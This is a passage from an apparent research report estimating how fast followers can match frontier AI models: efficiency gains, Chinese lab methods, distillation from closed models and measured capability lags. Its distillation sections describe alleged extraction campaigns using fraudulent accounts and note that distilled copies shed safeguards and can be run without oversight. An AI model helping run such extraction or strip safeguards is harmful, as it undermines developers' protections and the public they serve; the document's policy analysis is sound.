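| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57× | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Existing models | 3× | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Existing models | 3× | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Existing models | 6× | 2.4 | 2.0 |
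| Epoch AI author's guess | Judgement, includes post-training | 10× | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Scher, 2025 | Existing models | 16× | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The range within a single estimate can be just as wide. The Epoch AI author's 80% range runs from a 2-fold to a 50-fold gain a year. With software alone, the wait is 6.3 years at the low rate and 1.1 years at the high rate.

For small actors, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains matters more than most of the uncertainty about cost in earlier sections. At threefold a year, doubling the price of the final run lengthens the wait by less than eight months, while a tenfold rate shortens it by more than two years. Including the experiments behind the run has a larger effect than doubling its price. Starting from the low estimate of $3.5 billion for the whole development programme, an actor with $10 million would wait 5.3 years at threefold and 2.5 years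 at tenfold, if the cost of experiments falls as fast as the cost of the run.

A growing budget also shortens the wait. If an actor can double its spending every year while costs fall threefold, the ratio of cost to budget falls sixfold a year, and the $800 million run becomes affordable in 2.4 years instead of 4.0.

The experiments probably give rates that are too low, because they leave out some categories of improvement. Estimates from existing models may be too high, because some of those models were trained using stronger ones or tuned to the benchmarks. The threefold annual fall in dollar cost that earlier sections assumed is therefore on the low side. It roughly matches Gundlach and colleagues' rate once cheaper chips are included. A developer that relies on withholding weights to give defenders time should plan for an annual fall closer to tenfold, because underestimating the fall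 is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate however small the training run becomes. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They tried to identify the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each.

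The exception was the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Both designs were trained at several sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. A developer that tested this algorithm only on small models would have little idea how much it could improve efficiency in large runs.

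Extending their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3×10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from the switch to Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla advice on how to divide compute between model size and text
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that cheaper hardware would give over ten years.

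Scale-dependent improvements would help small actors less in two ways. First, the performance effect is weaker, because a laboratory with a small budget gets a smaller improvement from the same published method. Second, the access effect slows down. When a new method halves the compute needed for some capability, the next method applies to a run half the size, where a scale-dependent improvement saves less. If the running example's cost falls threefold a year for two years, to $89 million, and only twofold a year after that, it reaches $10 million after 5.2 years instead of 4.0.

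It is less clear how much this matters for the actors in this debate. An H100 performs 10^16 operations in about half a minute, so the small scale in these experiments is far below any serious training run. With $10 million, an actor can buy about 6×10^24 operations at the running example's prices, nearly 500 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so it already gets the benefit of the Transformer. It could be held back if a newer method works best above 10^25 operations, but nobody has published experiments showing how common such methods are.

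The figures for 2023 are also extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, because the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

If most past progress came from adopting the Transformer, as their result suggests, followers can't repeat it, because they all use Transformers already. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on their work, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer. Future savings would then have to come from another invention as significant as the Transformer, or from better data and post-training. Epoch AI leans towards data as the explanation for the past year's improvement in capabilities, which came without much growth in training compute. That would be better for small actors,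 since good data can help at any scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have less capacity to spare for poor text.

### How efficient the Chinese labs are

Chinese developers had a strong reason to look for savings. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

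Many of the savings come from changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the earlier ones. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 replaces them with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it processes the text, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). The other 24 layers still apply attention to the whole text to recover details that the memory has lost. DeepSeek instead compresses its records of earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for a million tokens of text, these records take up about 2% of the memory that a common older design would need.

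*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, as saying that such algorithms simplify the attention calculations "by an order of magnitude". The saving over a whole training run is smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. If attention accounted for a fifth of a run's operations, a tenfold reduction in those operations would cut the total by only 18%. The savings are largest for very long texts, so they matter more for serving a model, and for reinforcement learning with long attempts, than for ordinary pre-training.

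K3 also saves compute through a very sparse mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only 16 of them. To reduce network traffic, the model compresses each token's data to half its size before sending it between chips.

Another new part, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, the version that K3 uses matched a standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It may have a drawback, because *DepthBench* (2026) tested the same version in models of 16 to 32 layers and found that it stops benefiting from added depth.

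Moonshot says that all its changes together, including better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. A saving of 20% is a factor of 1.25, so the other changes would have to contribute at least another factor of two. Only Moonshot has measured the total. K3 came a year after K2, and Ho and colleagues put the historical rate of improvement at threefold a year, so even at face value the total suggests that Moonshot kept up with the usual pace of progress rather than exceeding it.

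Xiong Wei, an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, said in July that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as their top foreign peers (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*). She attributed part of the gap to smaller models but more of it to algorithms and engineering. In September she added that research and development at some Chinese companies may cost less than 10% of what foreign rivals spend (Zhang, *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*).

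Part of that tenfold difference comes from timing. Open models, most of them Chinese, have stayed about six months behind the top American ones, and the cost of a given capability falls for everyone in that time. It falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months if the annual rate is threefold, and by 3.2 if it is tenfold. That leaves a factor of roughly three to six for UBS's other explanations. Distillation also accounts for some of this, though people disagree about how much. The private bank Lombard Odier thinks many claims of a Chinese cost advantage underestimate distillation's contribution.

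The American half of the comparison is also uncertain, because the leading American labs don't publish their training costs or model designs. Several of Xiong's reasons, such as chips being busier when answering customers' requests, affect the cost of serving models rather than training them. Cheap electricity can't explain much either, since energy is a small part of the cost of a training run. A small research budget is not itself a sign of efficiency, because a company with less money will spend less however efficient it is.

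So the UBS figure is a poor basis for cutting the running example from $800 million to $80 million. A follower using the best published methods in late 2026 might reasonably expect to spend a few times less than a leader that trained an equally capable model a year earlier. The annual rates in the table already include that saving, so counting it again would understate the wait.

### What the richest labs can copy

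Moonshot published papers and code for Kimi Delta Attention (its fixed-size memory) and Attention Residuals. American labs can adopt these methods, although Moonshot kept K3's training data private, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes. Outsiders can't tell whether American labs have adopted them or had already found something better.

Chinese labs openly borrow from each other. Kimi K2 used a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and K3 adopted DeepSeek's way of merging several expert models into one. Raschka (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November, replaced the attention method in 24 of its layers with one based on DeepSeek's. SemiAnalysis traces Kimi Delta Attention to earlier work on simplified attention.

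The exchange with American labs is more one-sided, since they read Chinese papers but publish few of their own methods. Epoch AI points out that if a leader and a follower with a tenth of its compute both adopt the same improvement, the tenfold gap remains. If the improvement works better at larger scale, the leader gains more from it than the lab that invented it did.

Some advantages are harder for a rich lab to copy. If its own model is the strongest, it has no better one to learn from. It may also be slower to try a risky new design, because a failed run costs it far more. Epoch AI thinks this encourages labs with little compute to experiment more boldly, but still expects the richest labs to make most of the important discoveries.

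Copying protects the leaders' position at the frontier, but it doesn't keep older capabilities expensive. South Korea's A.X K2, a model from a national effort to build AI domestically, is an example of the access effect. It has 33 billion active weights and was pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Pre-training therefore took 1.6×10^24 operations, half of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, and would cost about $2.6 million on the running example's assumptions. Its developers describe the model as competitive with leading open-weight models.

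A lab that publishes a good method therefore shortens the wait for everyone with the skill to use it. If several such papers raised the annual fall in cost from threefold to fourfold, the actor with $10 million would match the running example after 3.2 years instead of 4.0, whether or not the leaders adopted the same methods.

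## Allowing for training on another model's outputs

Developers that keep a model's weights private usually still sell access to the model, and a rival can train on its outputs. The rival then gains some of the model's ability without obtaining the weights. If that gain were large enough, withholding the weights would not restrict anyone who could open an account.

### How one model learns from another

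In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described distillation as training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns one word a probability of 70%, a second 20% and a third 10%, the student is trained to match all three. A customer of a closed model sees only the word the model outputs. Lambert therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that nobody can distill a closed model in this strict sense, and that "synthetic data" is a better name for what rivals do.

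A rival writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, collects the teacher model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because they show the method as well as the result. The teacher may have needed millions of failed attempts to find that method, but an answer can lay it out for the student in a few thousand tokens. The two models can differ in size and design. The student learns mainly the abilities that the prompts bring out.

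A rival can also use the teacher to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, to write practice tasks or to clean up raw data.

### What R1 passed on to smaller models

DeepSeek provided the clearest public test when it used R1 to train six smaller open-weight models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training each of them on the same 800,000 examples, in two or three passes. At about 5,000 tokens each, the examples total 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion weights on them for three passes would take about 1,850 chip-hours, or $3,700, on the running example's assumptions.

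Epoch AI compares R1's scores with those of four student models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong school students, MATH is a collection of contest problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
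| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight student scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The smallest student answers about a third of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among the four options. Even the mathematics results somewhat overstate how well the small models do, because DeepSeek started the two smallest students from versions of Qwen that already specialized in mathematics.

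Epoch AI's notes classify these student models as strict distillation, with access to the teacher's probabilities, but the R1 paper describes ordinary training on text that R1 generated. If the paper is right, an outsider who could see R1's reasoning could have done the same without the weights, so the experiment is a better guide to copying a closed model.

For small models, training on a teacher model's outputs also seems to work better than reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites DeepSeek's finding that a student model trained on R1's outputs averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for a comparable model trained only by reinforcement learning. But in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, the student led by less than two points, 60.71 to 58.91. The gain evidently depends on the teacher, the student and how well the developer does the reinforcement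 learning.

### How far distillation narrows a compute gap

Epoch AI calculates that an undistilled model would need several times as much pre-training compute as the models distilled from R1 to match them on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. A developer that cares only about contest mathematics can therefore save far more compute through distillation than one that wants a generally capable model.

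There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens and therefore a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the Olmo team made other improvements at the same time. Someone also has to pay to run the teacher model, which took the Olmo team millions of chip-hours. A follower that buys answers from a closed model is in effect renting the leader's chips to make part of its training data.

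OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI considers that comparison a little optimistic because the mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests.

Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If severalfold means threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had three-tenths. Its delay would shrink from 2.1 years to 1.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, or from a year to about six months if they fall tenfold a year.

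### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the companies targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a later accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, covering 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June.

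The last column gives a rough price for the data, based on Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed for training tasks.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $23,000–56,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.5–1.3 million |
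| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $2–4.9 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | $4.3–10.8 million |

Even the highest figure for MiniMax is under 4% of what the company spent on R&D compute in a year. Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax totals could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's supervised training used about 20 billion tokens. Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, though by his token estimate they could contain nearly as much text as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. A large lab with its own reasoning models would gain little from that much text, but a small group starting from an ordinary open model might gain a lot.

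Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, and Google reported attempts against Gemini, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. All three companies sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents provides better evidence that the practice is common. It found Chinese organizations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports. Neither the complaints nor the review shows how much the practice improved the resulting models, and Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure this.

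On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed it.

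### The dispute over DeepSeek's cost

The agencies also called DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost "misleading", because it leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek obtained through "extensive malicious distillation". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no accounting of their own.

SecureWorld lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude and Gemini among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used. Nearly all of these came out after the original V3 and R1 and could have helped only later versions, which weakens part of the allegation. But some of the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have contributed to the originals.

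Buying the data would not have cost much in any case. Ten billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000, less than 3% of $5.6 million. Osmonbekov quotes the agencies as saying that the extracted capabilities were "worth billions", apparently referring to what American companies had spent to develop them. That may be a fair measure of those companies' loss, but an estimate of replication costs should count only what the follower pays. It should also account for whether the next follower could still buy the same data, because if the leaders shut distillers out, a newcomer would have to make the data itself or hire experts to write it.

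### China's denial and the case for engineering

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry's response, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), was different. It called the accusations groundless but described distillation as a common and neutral practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry was disputing the word "malicious" more than the claim that Chinese companies train on American outputs. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

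Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that a follower can't copy a model's architecture or efficiency from its answers. Chinese labs have published a good deal of original work in these areas, including the more efficient attention methods that the analyst Brendan Burke credits for their progress. The paper is right on this point, because Claude's answers don't show how to design an attention layer. But a lab with its own efficient design can still train its model on another model's answers to copy that model's skills. The paper also gives an example of American copying, in which the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on.

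Some people who train models think Washington exaggerates the effect of distillation. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from its own reinforcement learning afterwards. American labs pay human experts for that starting point, while Chinese labs prefer to copy models because it is much cheaper. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason by reinforcement learning without examples from experts or other models, though less efficiently and with some odd results, such as mixing languages.

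According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. But Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. His view is plausible because Moonshot's post-training starts with supervised examples, so Moonshot would have needed Fable 5's answers before most of that training. Earlier Claude models could still have helped.

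Since the autumn, American companies have made distillation harder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic added new safeguards in October. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek to such measures and to new limits on overseas chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is equally pessimistic about the labs' prospects. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent labs most because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

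Because the new chip rule arrived at almost the same time, nobody can yet tell how much of the delay comes from losing the teacher model and how much from losing the chips. If the affected labs keep releasing competitive models over the next year, the agencies' description of distillation as "the core" of the labs' work will look exaggerated.

### What a follower can't learn from answers

The R1 students already show one limit of distillation, which is that smaller students lose breadth. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers may also be more likely to tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling facts. This makes sense, because 4 billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a style of reasoning but contain only a tiny part of what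 a model learns from trillions of pre-training tokens.

The student also needs its own reinforcement learning, which works best on attempts the model has made itself. A teacher's solutions contain steps the student would seldom take and leave out the mistakes it usually makes. For instance, a model trained only on perfect bug fixes hasn't practised recovering after its first fix breaks something else. Another model's attempts can't replace the student's own, as Lambert wrote in Interconnects, so the follower still has to pay for chips, environments and graders.

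Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. It helps most when a lab enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, where a few good examples get the model started. Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. Open research teams have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller one often works better.

Withholding a model's weights also makes distillation less effective, even when it doesn't prevent it. The method Moonshot used to merge its nine experts into K3 requires running the teacher model and reading its probabilities. Outsiders can do that with an open-weight model, but not with a model whose developer sells only its answers. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, which outsiders can't imitate even when weights are published.

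A student model can overtake its teacher, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that Chinese labs distill American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. A lab that distills from a good teacher model and has enough compute of its own could also get ahead, though Lambert thinks this unlikely.

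### Not selling the best model

The surest defence is to keep a model inside the company or limit it to a few trusted customers, because a follower can't train on answers it can't get. In February, Lambert thought no leading lab would soon risk giving up its API, because selling access is such a basic part of the business. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, though not to prevent distillation, and it kept selling its other models.

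Keeping a model private costs the developer revenue. A cheaper option is to distill the private model into the models it sells, so that rivals can only distill those. Rivals still get some of the private model's ability, but each round of distillation may lose some breadth. A developer can also sell a model that refuses requests in one dangerous field. As long as the refusals work, a rival gets few answers to copy in that field.

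If the copying succeeds, the copy's owner, not the original developer, decides which requests it refuses and whether to publish its weights. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original.

### What distillation saves a funded lab and a small group

Distillation would help a lab that could nearly afford the running example, but most of the cost would remain. If distillation cuts the compute needed threefold, the final run falls from $800 million to $267 million, and the 90-day cluster shrinks from 185,000 chips to about 62,000. If it cuts compute sixfold, Olmo 3's upper bound, the run would cost $133 million and need 31,000 chips. The lab might pay $6 million for 400 billion tokens of answers and save much more than that on experts and computing. It would still need its own pre-training or an open base model, its own reinforcement learning, and people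 who know how to combine them.

The saving also overlaps with the efficiency gains in the previous section, because some of the models behind those annual rates were distilled. An estimate that applies a tenfold annual fall in cost and then divides by three for distillation probably counts part of the saving twice. The lower, experimental rates are safer for estimates that add distillation separately.

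A small group that wants only one skill would need $3,700 of computing and, at $15 per million tokens, $60,000 of answers to repeat what DeepSeek did with its 32-billion-weight student. Training one of the nine experts in the running example by reinforcement learning would cost at least $9 million. The cheap student would be less reliable, particularly in long tasks where it has to recover from its own mistakes, and somebody would have to recognize which of the teacher's answers were wrong. But a university laboratory or a criminal group could afford the student, though not the original model.

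Such a group mostly gains independence from the developer. If it can get thousands of good answers about a skill, it can already use that skill through the service, until the developer notices and closes its account. A distilled copy keeps working after that, and using it leaves no record with the developer. If an open-weight model already has the skill, the group can download that model and doesn't need distillation. Such a group's access to the skill therefore depends less on the cost of training than on whom the developer sells to and whether the model refuses to show the skill.

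## Checking the estimate against how fast followers have caught up

The earlier estimates add up what a follower would have to pay for. Past releases provide a separate check, because they show how long followers have taken to catch up. Most measurements put open-weight models three to ten months behind the leaders. They would be years behind if only budgets as large as the leaders' could produce models this capable.

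### Measuring a lag

A capability lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level and a follower reaching it. To measure it, researchers need one scale for models that took different tests. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores:

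predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

Small choices in method can change the lag a great deal. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, has an ECI of 148.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, has 150.0. If we take those scores at face value, the frontier passed K2.5's level when GPT-5 came out, and the lag is 5.7 months. But the 1.8-point difference is well within the margin of error. If we treat the two models as tied, K2.5 had caught up with every model released before Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November, and the lag is only 2.3 months.

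Both figures are backward-looking: they measure how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. If both sides improve steadily,

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ the frontier's points per year

forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ the follower's points per year

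If the gap is 8 points and the frontier gains 16 points a year, the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is eight months if the follower gains 12 points a year, but four months if it gains 24. Nobody can observe the forward-looking lag until the follower reaches the frontier's current level, so nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

### What the measurements found

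Epoch AI has published several measurements of how fast followers have caught up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

| Source | Followers | Rule or test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | ECI, statistical ties count | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | ECI, statistical ties count | 4 months |
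| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same models | ECI, follower must score higher | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI, within one point | 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | An ECI for hacking | 6–7 months |

The first figure, which Epoch rounds to three months, has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap has sometimes closed completely, as in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increase from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, especially because Epoch averaged the first figure over capability levels and the second over days.

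Chinese models have a longer average lag partly because the rule for ties is stricter, and partly because Meta, a US company, published some of the best early open-weight models. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the simulated attacks it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests open models have gained ground. It warns that the smaller lag doesn't predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

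### Why the figures disagree

Followers seem to train their models towards public benchmarks more than the leaders do. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The difference may be slightly exaggerated, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Even so, someone who relies on public tests could underestimate the lag by almost half.

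The choice of benchmarks matters too, even for a single model. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators looked for the closed model it most resembled. They included CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and yaroslavvb (2026), whose *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
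|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The longest lag is twice the shortest, even though both are for the same model and release date. Similarly, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag twice as long as Epoch's average for that spring.

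Lags also depend on release dates, which can come long after a model is finished. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, it had the model for 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5, which belongs to the same class. Assuming that a follower released its own model immediately, a four-month lag between public releases would then mean that it finished its model nearly eight months after the leader. Models that a leader never releases don't appear in the figures.

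Most of these biases make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, so for a broad range of real work, a lag of six to ten months is more plausible than the headline figures of three or four months.

### Whether followers are getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models need to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of AI. They distinguish an early era of scaling, an era of reasoning models and the current era of agents. For each era, they measured how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model, using different benchmarks each time because developers eventually master any test.

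The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with it 8.5 months later. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. If the catch-up time halved with each era, it would have been about 17 months in the first era, in which Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which closed model the catch-up time is measured from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time is 70% of the previous era's rather than half. The method also counts a follower as caught up once it matches the era's first model, even if the frontier has advanced since then. By the time R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead.

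Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3 even though Kimi K3 had higher benchmark scores, which suggests that a lab can match a rival's scores without having caught up. They also consider whether longer safety testing now makes American labs look slower, but point out that GPT-4's delay was even longer.

Another halving would bring the catch-up time to 2.4 months, less than the roughly three months Epoch thinks a follower would need for training alone. On the 17 benchmarks above, the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Followers catch up much faster than they did in 2023, but there is little reason to assume the lag will keep shrinking.

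### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in the evaluator Arena's tests. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40% less than Opus.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) examined these results more closely. Moonshot had published scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking or long documents. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on a preliminary ECI of 155.5. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics,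 it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

Preliminary scores can change considerably as more results come in. Kimi K2 was 15 points behind GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores. By May 2026, the gap between the same two models was 9 points.

scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking lag to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and whose ECI is probably about 161. If Chinese models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends are steeper and point to late December 2026, after almost nine months. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February, which adds another 1.4 months. These are extrapolations from a handful of models, but they illustrate how a follower can be five months behind looking backward and nine to eleven months behind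 looking forward.

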